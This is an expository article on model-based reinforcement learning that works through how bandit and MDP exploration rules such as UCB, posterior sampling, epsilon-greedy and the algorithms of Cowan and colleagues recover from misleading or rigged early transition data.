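# How Exploring Learning Agents Respond to Misleading Early Data

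## Agents that learn a transition model while they act

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents improve their choices by acting and observing the results. A model-based agent estimates how its environment responds to each action, acts in the way that would be best if the estimate were correct, and refines the estimate with new observations. Its data and decisions therefore depend on each other. Early estimates rest on few observations, so a handful of unrepresentative ones can make a good action look bad. If the agent then avoids that action, it gathers no more data about it.

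Cowan, Katehakis and Pirutinsky (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an unlucky streak of data can fool an agent that learns a transition model while it acts, and how much it loses before it recovers. In a longer paper, *Accelerating the Computation of UCB and Related Indices for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the same three researchers tied the question to data security and risk assessment and tested four algorithms by rigging the first sixty transitions. Answering this question requires knowing exactly what the agent estimates, what "best" means, and how to measure the loss.

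### The model and the estimate

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Cowan and colleagues assume that the sets of states and actions are finite and that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities.

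A machine has two states, Up and Down. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each hour in Up and 0 for each hour in Down. In Up, the agent can only run the machine, which fails by the next hour with probability 0.2. In Down, it can choose an overhaul, which gets the machine running by the next hour with probability 0.8, or a quick fix, which does so with probability 0.3. Neither repair reduces the reward, so the overhaul is better, but the agent has to learn this.

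The gain of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is its long-run average reward per step. If a repair works with probability q, the machine spends a fraction q/(q + 0.2) of its time in Up. Always overhauling therefore has a gain of 0.8, and always using the quick fix has a gain of 0.6. In larger problems nobody can compare all the policies by hand, and the standard tool is the optimality equation, which must hold for every state x:

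$$\phi + v_x = \max_a \Big( r(x,a) + \sum_y p(y \mid x,a)\, v_y \Big)$$

Here φ is the highest attainable gain, and v_x is the value of being in state x relative to that average. Only differences between the v's matter, so we can set v_Down to zero. The equations are then φ + v_Up = 1 + 0.8 v_Up for Up and φ = max(0.8 v_Up, 0.3 v_Up) for Down. The solution is v_Up = 1 and φ = 0.8, and the overhaul attains the maximum.

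An agent that doesn't know the probabilities solves the same equation with estimates in their place. Cowan and colleagues count transitions and use

$$\hat p(y \mid x,a) = \frac{N(x,a,y) + 1}{N(x,a) + |S|}$$

where N(x,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state x, N(x,a,y) is the number of those times on which state y followed, and |S| is the number of states. The added 1 keeps every estimate above zero. (The paper calls this the maximum likelihood estimate. Strictly, it is the average of the agent's beliefs if it began by regarding all transition probabilities as equally plausible; the maximum likelihood estimate is the raw fraction.) The table of these estimates is the agent's transition model, and the policy that solves the equation for it is the estimated optimal policy.

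Suppose that the agent's first two overhauls both fail, which happens with probability 0.04, and that one of its first two quick fixes works. The estimates are then 1/4 for the overhaul and 2/4 for the quick fix, so the estimated optimal policy is to use the quick fix. The agent has calculated correctly, but its four observations are misleading.

### What a wrong action costs

Regret is the expected reward lost by time T compared with an agent that knew the true model. It splits up in a convenient way:

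$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{x} \sum_{a\ \text{wrong in}\ x} \mathbb{E}[N_T(x,a)]\,\Delta(x,a) + O(1)$$

The first factor is the expected number of times the agent takes the wrong action a in state x. The second, Δ(x,a), is the loss per use, the amount by which that action falls short of the maximum in the optimality equation under the true probabilities. The remainder O(1) stays bounded however long the agent runs. For the quick fix, the loss per use is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An agent that always uses it spends 40% of its time in Down, so it loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per step, which is the difference between the two gains. Over 10,000 steps it loses 2,000. The loss due to a bad start therefore depends on how many extra uses of wrong actions it causes.

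That number can't be zero even for an excellent learner. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, established this for bandits, which are MDPs with a single state. Burnetas and Katehakis extended the result in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (1997) to finite MDPs in which every policy keeps returning to every state. For each wrong action,

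$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_T(x,a)]}{\ln T} \ge \frac{1}{K(x,a)}$$

so the agent must use the action at least about ln T / K times. K is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how easily data from one probability distribution can be told apart from another. Between distributions p and q it equals the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes. K(x,a) is the smallest divergence between the action's true transition probabilities and any alternative that would make it the single best action in that state.

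For the quick fix, the nearest such alternative is a success rate just above 0.8, so K = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. With T = 10,000, this gives roughly 16 quick fixes and a loss of about 8. With a million steps, it gives roughly 24 quick fixes. The theorem holds in the limit of large T, so these figures are only a guide.

The agent needs that many tries to rule out a world where quick fixes work slightly more than 80% of the time. After n quick fixes, its record will typically show about 30% successes, but the same record could turn up in that other world with a probability of roughly e^(−nK). An agent that then gave up on the quick fix would lose a fixed amount on every later step there, so its expected loss in that world is of the order of T·e^(−nK). If it stops after half of ln T / K tries, this loss grows like the square root of T. If it stops after the full ln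 T / K tries, T·e^(−nK) is about one. Alternatives further away take fewer tries to rule out. A success rate of 0.9, for example, takes about 9 tries over the same 10,000 steps, so the nearest alternative determines how many tries the agent needs.

The argument assumes that the agent's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every MDP of the class under study, a condition that Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, call consistency. Without it the bound fails, because an agent built to overhaul every time has no regret on this machine, though it has a great deal on a machine where the quick fix is better. Boone and Maillard also extend the bound to MDPs in which the agent can reach every state but may have to travel there deliberately to test an action. The bound then depends on the routes available and is hard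 to compute in general.

### Rules for exploring

A greedy agent always follows the policy it estimates to be optimal. After data make an action look bad, the agent tries it again only if its preferred action comes to look even worse.

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best on most steps, and picks an action at random on a small fraction of them, epsilon. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) recounts that Robbins proposed an early version of this idea in 1952. His rule was to play the apparent leader of two options except at sparse times fixed in advance, when the player must take the one tried less often. If epsilon stays constant, the agent keeps taking wrong actions at a constant rate and its regret grows in proportion to T, so epsilon has to shrink over time, though not too fast.

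An agent using an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each action by the highest value still plausible given the data, then takes the action with the highest score. The range of plausible values is wide for an action with few trials, and in the usual versions of the rule it widens slowly while the action goes untried. This widening eventually brings the agent back to an action that looked bad in early data.

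An agent using posterior sampling draws a random model from its beliefs and acts as if that model were true. If the agent began with all success rates equally plausible, then after the four observations above, a draw for the overhaul beats a draw for the quick fix exactly one time in five. The unlucky agent would therefore still overhaul on 20% of its next visits to Down, while a greedy agent with the same record would not overhaul at all.

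### Chance, bad records and attackers

Early data can mislead by chance alone when the observations are accurate but few. The probability that the first n overhauls all fail is 0.2 to the power n. Even a small probability matters to anyone who runs many agents, because about forty of a thousand independent machines would have their first two overhauls both fail.

Misleading early estimates can also come from a wrong prior or a biased record. Suppose an engineer loads the agent with the repair log of an older machine, in which 2 of 20 overhauls worked. The counting formula treats these entries as observations and estimates the overhaul's success rate at 3/22, or 0.14. At the true success rate, it takes about eight more overhauls to raise the estimate past 0.3. An agent that had seen only two unlucky failures would need one success. Using many agents gives no protection if they all start from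 the same log, because it misleads every one of them.

Finally, an attacker chooses false data for its effect. Changing the outcomes of two overhauls would be enough here. The relevant measure of this risk is how much data the attacker has to alter to cause a given loss, rather than the probability of bad luck, so this is a question of data security.

The counts are the only evidence such an agent has, so equal counts at equal times lead to the same behaviour whether they came from luck, a bad log or sabotage. One experiment with rigged counts can therefore show how an agent recovers from any of the three. It doesn't measure how often bad starts occur, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps interfering, because the agent then has to recover using false data.

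### Why the agent may not correct the error

Suppose a technician tosses a coin to choose each repair and records what happens. Two early failures of the overhaul lower its estimated success rate only temporarily, because the coin keeps selecting the overhaul however low the estimate is. After ten more overhauls with eight successes, the estimate is 9/14, or 0.64. After a hundred more with eighty successes, instead of ten, it is 0.78.

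The greedy agent always chooses the repair with the higher estimate. Its estimate for the quick fix settles at the true value of 0.3, while its estimate for the overhaul stays at 0.25 because the agent collects no new data on overhauls. It tries the overhaul again only if a bad run of quick fixes lowers the quick-fix estimate below 0.25. The probability of this, calculated as a random walk, is 0.53. The other 47% of agents with those first four observations never overhaul again.

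If each agent begins with two trials of each repair, about 0.8% of agents draw that record and then stay stuck, losing 0.2 per step forever. By step 10,000, each of these agents has lost about 2,000. Averaged over all agents, the loss from this one kind of bad start is about 16, which is already twice the lower bound and keeps growing in proportion to T.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this happens for bandits in which the agent knows a finite list of candidate reward functions. They call a candidate a decoy if it correctly predicts the reward of the action it ranks best, but that action is actually inferior. If the list contains a decoy and the greedy agent starts with one sample of each action, there is a positive, though possibly very small, probability that it takes the decoy's action forever, so its expected regret grows in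 proportion to T. If there is no decoy, regret grows only logarithmically. For example, there is no decoy when the average rewards of two actions add up to a known total, because every trial of one also measures the other, but the machine's repairs are not linked in this way.

Control theorists had encountered this difficulty long before. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) traces it to Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control", the task of regulating a system while disturbing it enough to learn about it. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) describe later results in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. Mandl showed in 1974 that an agent acting on its maximum likelihood model finds the true model if any two candidate models differ at every state and action, since every action is then informative. The machine does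 not meet this condition, because a model with the overhaul at 0.25 and one with it at 0.8 predict the same results from quick fixes. Borkar and Varaiya proved in 1979 that without Mandl's condition, the estimates converge only to a model that is right about the actions the agent ends up taking.

Kumar and Becker also concluded in 1982 that the best gain possible under the final model can't exceed the best gain possible in reality, because the model predicts the final policy's gain correctly and that policy is the best one under the model. For the stuck agent, these gains are 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining errors are therefore pessimistic. If the quick fix had worked on both of its first tries, its estimate would have been 3/4, and the agent would have used it and soon seen the estimate fall. But the agent doesn't try an overhaul it underrates, so that error goes uncorrected. This is the case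 for optimism, a deliberate bias towards models that predict more reward. UCB rules are one form of it. In *Optimistic World Models* (2026), Mete, Sheikh and colleagues argue that current neural-network agents that train their policies inside a learned model have the same problem.

Optimism keeps the agent from being trapped permanently, but the agent still corrects itself more slowly than the technician with the coin. The technician overhauls on half of all visits to Down, so the technician's regret grows in proportion to T. An agent that keeps its regret logarithmic can try an action that looks inferior only a logarithmic number of times, even if the action looks inferior by mistake.

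## How long recovery takes in a two-action example

In a bandit with two actions, we can calculate how long an agent avoids a good action after misleading early data. We calculated the figures below for this example rather than measuring them in an experiment, except where we name a source.

Both actions give normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, and the better action's mean is higher by D = 0.1. Before the agent starts, it receives n observations of the better action, which average 0.4 below that action's true mean. Its estimate for the worse action equals the true mean, as it nearly would after long use. The better action therefore appears worse by g = 0.3. Each time the agent chooses the worse action, it loses 0.1 in expected reward compared with choosing the better one.

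With 10 observations, chance alone produces a shortfall of 0.4 or more about one time in 10. This falls to about one in 32,000 with 100 observations and one in 130 million with 200. Large values of n therefore represent a biased record or planted data more than bad luck.

### The wait under a UCB rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a UCB rule that gives each action the score

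$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where r̄_a is the average reward observed from action a, n_a is the number of observations of it, and t is the current step. The square root is the action's bonus for uncertainty.

Leave out the rival's own bonus for the moment. The agent then returns to the better action once that action's bonus exceeds its apparent deficit:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}} > g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t > e^{\,n g^2/2}$$

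With g = 0.3, this happens at about step 90 for n = 100, step 8,100 for n = 200 and step 730,000 for n = 300. The step number doubles with every 15 or so additional misleading observations.

The step count t includes the n misleading observations, so for n = 100 the agent has already passed step 90 when it makes its first choice, and it doesn't wait at all. The wait begins to matter only when n is a little above 100, then grows very fast as n increases.

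The formula follows from how many observations the rule allows. By step t, an action that looks worse by g gets about 2 ln t / g² observations, which is 22 ln t here. The misleading observations count towards that number, so an agent that starts with 200 of them won't try the action again until ln t reaches 9, at step 8,100. For rewards of this kind, 2 ln t / g² is also Lai and Robbins's lower bound on observations of an action that really is worse by g. The agent can't tell from its record whether the action is really worse or the early data were misleading, so a rule that explores no more than necessary has to wait about this long.

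The rival's bonus makes the wait longer. If the agent has used the rival on all the other steps, including that bonus delays the return to about step 2,000 for n = 100, 36,000 for n = 200 and 1.1 million for n = 300. Small records still do little harm. With n = 10, the agent returns by about step 35, after using the rival some 25 times for a total loss of 2.5. The rest of the example uses the simpler formula, which is adequate for showing how the wait depends on n and g.

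### Repairing the estimate

Returning to the better action once doesn't repair its estimate. After m new observations that average the true mean, the combined average is still too low by 0.4n/(n + m). The agent ranks the better action first again when this error falls below D, which requires

$$m = \frac{n g}{D}$$

new observations. Here that is 3n, or 600 for n = 200.

Under the UCB rule, these observations come quickly once they start. Suppose that n = 200 and the first new observation equals the true mean. With the updated average and 201 observations, the calculated return is at step 7,500. That step has already passed, so the agent takes the action again immediately and keeps taking it until it has corrected the estimate. If the first new observation is instead one standard deviation below the mean, the return moves to step 10,200 and the agent waits another 2,100 steps. A random-walk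 approximation suggests that such setbacks roughly double the delay on average.

### The wait under posterior sampling

If the agent began with no opinion about the means, its belief about the better action after n observations is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, centred on the observed average. On each step, the agent draws a value from this distribution and takes the action if the draw exceeds the rival's mean. The expected wait is therefore

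$$\frac{1}{P(Z > g\sqrt{n})} \approx g\sqrt{2\pi n}\; e^{\,n g^2/2}$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. This gives about 740 steps for n = 100, 90,000 for n = 200 and 9.8 million for n = 300. The exponent is the same as for UCB, but the factor in front makes the mean wait about 8 to 13 times as long.

The wait also varies much more under posterior sampling than under the UCB rule. The UCB rule has no randomness of its own, so two agents with the same record return at the same step. Posterior sampling makes an independent draw at each step with the same small chance of success, so the standard deviation of the wait is about as large as its mean. For n = 200, one agent in ten returns within about 9,500 steps, while one in twenty waits more than 270,000.

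The two rules differ even more over the whole recovery. Under UCB, the bonus depends on the total number of steps, so an agent that has waited long enough for one try has usually waited long enough for the next. An agent using posterior sampling starts a new wait after every try. For n = 200, one new observation at the true mean shortens the expected wait only from 90,000 steps to 84,000. If every new observation equalled the true mean, the waits would add up to about 1.4 million steps, and lower observations would make the total longer.

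### Greedy and epsilon-greedy agents

A greedy agent never returns to the better action in this example, because its estimate for the other action stays 0.3 higher. In practice that estimate would fluctuate, but it would rarely fall far enough for the agent to switch back. If the agent has 100 accurate observations of the other action, the chance that the action's average ever falls 0.3 below its true mean is under 0.3%.

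A greedy agent can permanently abandon the better action after trying each action once. In the standard example, given by Slivkins and colleagues, rewards are 0 or 1, and the better action returns 0 on its first try while the worse action returns 1. The worse action's average can never fall to 0 after that, so the agent never tries the better action again. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this happens to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of agents.

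Their general proof uses a wrong model, the decoy, and combines two events. In the first, the average of the observations from the decoy's preferred action stays close to that action's true mean forever. In the second, the first observations of all the other actions happen to match the decoy. The events are independent because they concern different actions, and each has a positive probability. The example above assumes that both occur.

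Slivkins and colleagues find that on problems where a greedy agent avoids linear regret whatever data it starts with, almost any sensible algorithm would too. They also find that a greedy agent can succeed when circumstances vary enough from step to step and rewards depend on them linearly. For linear bandits without such variation, it fails on almost every problem.

An epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon fixed at 0.1 picks at random on 10% of its steps and so takes the better action on at least 5%. It returns after 20 steps on average and collects the 3n observations it needs in about 60n steps. The recovery time is thus proportional to n:

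| Misleading observations | UCB: step of first return | Posterior sampling: mean wait for first return | Epsilon fixed at 0.1: full recovery | New observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 (already passed) | 740 | 6,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 8,100 | 90,000 | 12,000 | 600 |
| 300 | 730,000 | 9.8 million | 18,000 | 900 |

Even after it recovers, however, the epsilon-greedy agent takes the worse action on 5% of its steps, so it keeps losing an average of 0.005 per step. With n = 300, it still has the lower total loss for a long time. The UCB agent loses about 73,000 before it first returns to the better action, and the epsilon-greedy agent's total loss doesn't reach that level until about step 14 million. With n = 200, the UCB agent loses only about 790 before returning, so the epsilon-greedy agent's advantage disappears early.

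Auer and colleagues show that an agent can avoid the permanent loss by reducing epsilon in proportion to 1/t. Their rule sets epsilon to cK/(d²t), capped at 1, where K is the number of actions, d is a lower bound on the best action's lead and c is a constant chosen by the designer. With c = 5 and d = 0.1, the agent acts at random for its first 1,000 steps, which gives it about 500 new observations of the better action. For n = 200 it needs about 600, and it has the remaining 100 by about step 1,200. With c = 0.5, random choices become rarer after step 100, and the same recovery takes about 6 million steps. The number of random tries grows only as ln t, so the recovery time is again exponential in n, at a rate that depends on c.

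A large c gives a much faster recovery than UCB because the random tries don't depend on how bad the action looks. For the same reason, the agent keeps testing actions after it has enough data to reject them. With c = 5, it loses about 50 ln T in reward to exploration in this example. Auer and colleagues compared the rules on seven bandits with two or ten actions, using 100 runs of 100,000 steps each. Epsilon-greedy agents with a well-chosen c almost always did best, but no single value worked reasonably well on all seven bandits, and performance fell quickly when c was poorly chosen. They also set d to the true lead, which an agent in use would not know.

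### Why the opposite error corrects itself

In the reverse case, the agent estimates the better action accurately, but its first n observations of the worse action average 0.4 above that action's true mean. The worse action then appears to lead by 0.3. This mistake is the same size as before, and correcting it again takes 3n new observations.

A greedy agent with n = 200 that overestimates the worse action keeps choosing it, and those choices supply the data that correct the estimate. After about 600 uses, the estimate falls below that of the better action and the agent switches, having lost about 60 in total. If the same agent instead underestimates the better action, it never switches.

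Organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners who repeat what has succeeded become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and novel ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes people and organisations more likely to stick with alternatives that really are poor. The epsilon-greedy agent's permanent loss is a simple example of this drawback.

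The bias can arise even when learners keep sampling an alternative after poor early results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who observes an alternative twice, then takes ten more observations if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The rewards have a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after the ten extra observations, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after the single one. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.14, and 59% end up with a negative average. The learners only take plain averages, so the bias comes entirely from how much data they collect. It disappears as observations accumulate.

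This result applies to exploring agents, which use an action less when it looks bad but don't give it up. Denrell also shows that correct Bayesian updating removes only part of the problem. Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average across all the environments they might face. But with normal distributions, most learners still end up with estimates below their prior mean if they sample more after encouraging results. The average stays right because a minority have high estimates.

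### When it is rational to stop learning

Economists had reached a related conclusion earlier. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product and chooses among a finite set of prices. He showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. One way this happens is that a run of unlucky experiences leaves the seller too pessimistic, which Rothschild called "persistence of error", according to Fishman and Rob (1997) in *Experimentation and Competition*. The more common term, incomplete learning, comes from McLennan's 1984 work on a seller who can choose any price in a range.

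The seller's policy is optimal because the seller discounts future profits. Suppose the agent in the two-action example values each reward at 99.9% of one received a step earlier, so that a permanent gain of 1 per step is worth 1,000 today. With n = 200 and no other evidence, it believes the better action has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being better. Learning the truth immediately, without giving up any reward, would be worth less than 0.0002 to it, while a single try would lower its expected reward by 0.3. Such an agent should never try the action again, even though the action is in fact better.

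Without discounting, the benefit of a correction has no such limit. For this reason, the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists incomplete learning among the field's myths. It cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the corresponding index rule learns completely without discounting. Whether a permanent mistake counts as a failure therefore depends on how much the designer cares about the distant future. It always counts as one when performance is measured by regret, because regret gives every step the same weight.

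A policy that looks only one step ahead can stop learning even without a pessimistic error. In one example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both models give a probability of 0.5 at a price of 1. A seller who assigns the second model a probability of two-thirds will charge 1, because that price maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. Neither a sale nor a refusal then changes the seller's belief. The best price is about 0.78 under one model and 1.33 under the other, so a price of 1 is wrong under both. Harrison and colleagues found two modifications of the policy that keep the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive.

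### Why logarithmic regret can hide a slow recovery

For the UCB agent, the wait and the repair depend on n, g and D but not on how long the agent runs. Once the agent has repaired its estimate, regret grows as it would have without the misleading data. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, give the typical growth for unit-variance normal rewards as (2/D) ln T. Leaving out setbacks, a run that continues past the recovery therefore has a regret of about

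$$\text{Regret}(T) \approx \frac{2}{D}\ln T + D\,e^{\,n g^2/2}$$

The misleading data add only the second term, which is constant in T. That term divided by ln T tends to zero as T grows, so the long-run growth rate is 20 ln T whether n is 0 or 300. A theorem about that rate therefore can't show how much loss the misleading data caused.

Over any realistic period, the constant can be nearly all of the regret. After a million steps, 20 ln T is about 276, while the wait adds about 790 for n = 200 and 73,000 for n = 300. The logarithmic term would take about 10^17 steps to reach 790, and a number of steps with almost 1,600 digits to reach 73,000. If the agent stops before its first return, the formula doesn't apply, because regret has grown in proportion to T the whole time.

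Bounds that hold at every step, not just in the limit, don't remove the difficulty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a lead of 0.1, the theorem of Auer and colleagues limits the expected regret of their UCB rule to 80 ln T + 0.43. The constant 0.43 is small because the theorem assumes that every observation is a genuine reward and averages over good and bad luck. Fan and Glynn show that a poor start for the best action is the most likely cause of unusually large regret, but a badly misleading record is so improbable that it adds little to the average. The bound doesn't cover an agent that already has such a record, and it doesn't apply if someone else supplied the data.

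Two algorithms with the same growth rate can recover at very different speeds. Fan and Glynn's figure of 20 ln T applies to both UCB and posterior sampling. But after 200 misleading observations, if all later observations equal the true mean, the UCB agent loses about 790 before it recovers, while the posterior sampling agent loses about 140,000.

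## Four rules for choosing which action to try

Unlike in a bandit, an agent in an MDP must compare where its actions lead as well as their rewards, so an error about one action can change how it values others. Cowan and colleagues compared four algorithms for this setting: MDP-UCB, OLP, MDP-DMED and MDP-PS. All four begin each step by estimating state values from the transition counts and using those values to judge the actions available in the current state. They differ only in how they account for uncertainty when making the final choice.

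### From transition counts to state values

Each algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities with the smoothed formula given earlier, (count + 1)/(total + number of states). It then picks out the actions in each state that it has sampled often enough to trust:

$$\hat A(x) = \{\, a : N(x,a) \ge (\ln N(x))^2 \,\}$$

Here N(x) is the number of visits to state x, and N(x,a) is the number of times action a has been used there. If no action passes, the algorithm keeps them all. With two actions used equally often, this happens at 6, 8, 10 and 12 visits.

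An agent that explores efficiently uses a wrong action only about ln t / K times. That count eventually falls below (ln N)², so only the best actions should then pass the test. But a good action can fail if the agent has neglected it. In the machine example, after two overhauls and two quick fixes, both actions pass because (ln 4)² is 1.9. If the agent uses the quick fix on its next visit, the threshold rises to 2.6 and the overhaul, used only twice, fails.

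Finally, the algorithm solves the optimality equation for the estimated model, using only the actions that passed. This gives an estimated value v̂ for each state. If action a in the current state x led to the next states with probabilities q, its value would be

$$L(a,q) = r(x,a) + \sum_y q_y \hat v_y$$

The final comparison covers every action in the current state, including those that failed the test. So the machine's agent values its states as if overhauls didn't exist, but it can still choose an overhaul.

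*IMED-RL* (Pesquerel and Maillard, 2022) compares this kind of procedure to policy iteration, a standard way of solving a known MDP. Policy iteration calculates the state values under the current policy, switches to any action that would do better given those values, and repeats. A learning agent has to do this with estimates, and it can only improve its choice in its current state.

Under all four rules, the agent considers alternative transition probabilities only for its current state. It never plans a route to a distant state to test an action there. The rules rely on the agent returning to every state whatever policy it follows. UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm that Cowan and colleagues left out of their comparison, searches for a near-best policy across all the complete models that are still plausible.

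### MDP-UCB

MDP-UCB gives each action the highest value it could have under any transition vector close enough to the estimate, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$u_a(t) = \sup_q \Big\{ L(a,q) : \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, q) \le \frac{\ln t}{N(x,a)} \Big\}$$

Suppose the machine has a third state, Slow, and the agent currently values Down at 0, Slow at 1 and Up at 2. By step 360 the agent has tried one repair 27 times, which left the machine Down 14 times, Slow 8 times and Up 5 times. The smoothed probability estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The repair brings no immediate reward, so its estimated value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. The permitted KL distance is ln 360 / 27 = 0.218.

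Searching directly for the best vector means solving for one unknown per state under a non-linear constraint, and the agent must repeat the search for every available action at every step. Tewari and Bartlett (2008) made this objection to the 1997 algorithm of Burnetas and Katehakis, on which MDP-UCB is based, in *Optimistic Linear Programming gives Logarithmic Regret for Irreducible MDPs*.

Cowan and colleagues removed most of that cost with Lagrange multipliers, a method for optimising under constraints. They showed that the best vector always has the form

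$$q_y = \frac{\hat p_y}{1 + (\hat v_y - \mu)/\lambda}$$

where μ is the highest attainable expected state value and λ is a negative number. Only these two numbers are unknown, and two equations determine them:

$$\sum_y \hat p_y \ln\Big(1 + \frac{\hat v_y - \mu}{\lambda}\Big) = \frac{\ln t}{N(x,a)}, \qquad \sum_y \frac{\hat p_y}{1 + (\hat v_y - \mu)/\lambda} = 1$$

For the repair, μ = 1.25 and λ = −1.25, so the expression 1 + (v̂ − μ)/λ equals 2 for Down, 1.2 for Slow and 0.4 for Up. The first equation holds because 0.5 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 1.2 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.218, and the second holds because 0.5/2 + 0.3/1.2 + 0.2/0.4 = 1. The most favourable plausible probabilities are therefore 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the repair's index is 1.25, well above its estimated value of 0.7.

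A computer can find the solution by bisection. For any trial value of μ, only one λ in the permitted range satisfies the second equation, and with that λ the left side of the first equation rises as μ rises. With 10,000 states the sums are longer, but there are still only two unknowns.

Cowan and colleagues timed the calculations on 15 randomly generated actions with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 states. MDP-PS was fastest, followed by the new forms of MDP-DMED and then MDP-UCB, both of which were far faster than a direct search. OLP, which Tewari and Bartlett had designed to be quick to compute, was slowest. Cowan and colleagues concluded that OLP no longer had any advantage, but said it probably came last because they ran it on a general-purpose optimiser instead of a specialised solver. The timings therefore show that the KL index is quick to compute but leave open whether OLP's index is too.

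The larger share of the computation now goes to solving the estimated model, which all four algorithms do. Pesquerel and Maillard put this at on the order of S²A operations per step for S states and A actions per state, compared with SA for computing the indices in their own related algorithm. With 1,000 states, solving the model takes about a thousand times as many operations as computing the indices.

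Osband and Van Roy argued in 2017 that an optimistic algorithm able to match the regret of posterior sampling would probably require too much computation to be practical. Cowan and colleagues offer MDP-UCB as evidence against this. But Osband and Van Roy were discussing finite-horizon problems and optimism about complete models, and Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that extending their analysis to that setting needs more work.

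### OLP

OLP, short for optimistic linear programming, replaces the KL distance with the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors:

$$u_a(t) = \sup_q \Big\{ L(a,q) : \|\hat p - q\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N(x,a)}} \Big\}$$

This index is easy to calculate by hand in the three-state example. The permitted L1 distance is √(2 × 0.218) = 0.66. Within that limit, the index is highest when 0.33 of probability moves from Down to Up, which gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53. The index is then 1.36, compared with 1.25 under MDP-UCB.

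For the same data, OLP's index is always at least as high as MDP-UCB's. By Pinsker's inequality, any vector within a KL distance of δ is also within an L1 distance of √(2δ), so OLP allows every vector that MDP-UCB allows and more. It therefore explores wrong actions more. For the machine's quick fix, Tewari and Bartlett's theorem limits regret to about 1.0 ln T in the long run, while the lower bound is 0.86 ln T.

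The gap widens when the best action is almost certain to succeed. If overhauls worked 99% of the time, the theorem would allow about 2.7 times as many quick fixes as the lower bound requires. A record with 70% failures is very strong evidence against a success rate of 99%, and the L1 distance understates how strong it is.

### MDP-DMED

MDP-DMED, which stands for deterministic minimum empirical divergence, works from the lower bound on how often an agent must try each action. It estimates that number and compares it with the number of uses so far:

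$$D_a(t) = \frac{\ln t}{\tilde K_a} - N(x,a), \qquad \tilde K_a = \inf_q \big\{ \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, q) : L(a,q) \ge \hat L^* \big\}$$

L̂* is the estimated value of the leading action, the one that currently looks best. K̃ is the smallest change in an action's transition probabilities that would raise its value to L̂*. If any action has a positive shortfall D, the agent takes the action with the largest D. Otherwise it takes the leading action.

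In the original machine example, suppose the agent is back in Down at step 10, after two failed overhauls and one success in two quick fixes. It estimates a success rate of 1/4 for the overhaul and 2/4 for the quick fix. The KL distance between these rates is 0.131, so the agent should have tried the overhaul about 18 times (ln 10 / 0.131). It has tried it twice, so it chooses the overhaul.

K̃ approximates the K in the lower bound. Cowan and colleagues describe the exact K as hard to compute. K̃ keeps the current state values fixed, which reduces the calculation to one equation in one unknown. Pesquerel and Maillard use the same one-variable formula and credit it to earlier work on bandits by Honda and Takemura, who also devised the original DMED rule.

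### MDP-PS

MDP-PS applies posterior sampling to the current state only. It draws a transition vector for each action there and takes the action with the highest resulting value. The draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors whose parameters act like counts:

$$Q_a \sim \mathrm{Dir}\big(N(x,a,y)\big)_{y \in S}, \qquad W_a = r(x,a) + \sum_y Q_{a,y}\,\hat v_y$$

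There is no optimisation to perform, which is why MDP-PS was fastest in the timings.

Cowan and colleagues describe these draws as coming from the agent's beliefs if it began with all transition vectors equally plausible. Those beliefs would have parameters N + 1, as in the smoothed estimates, but both 2019 papers print N. The difference matters when a count is zero. After two failed overhauls and no successes, the printed formula gives success a parameter of zero. A Dirichlet distribution isn't properly defined in that case, and in the limit every draw puts the overhaul's success rate at zero. With N + 1, the agent still overhauls on one visit in five, as calculated earlier. The printed formula works in the rigged test, where every count is at least 1, but its draws vary more narrowly around the misleading record's raw frequencies than draws using N + 1 would.

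### When each rule returns to a neglected action

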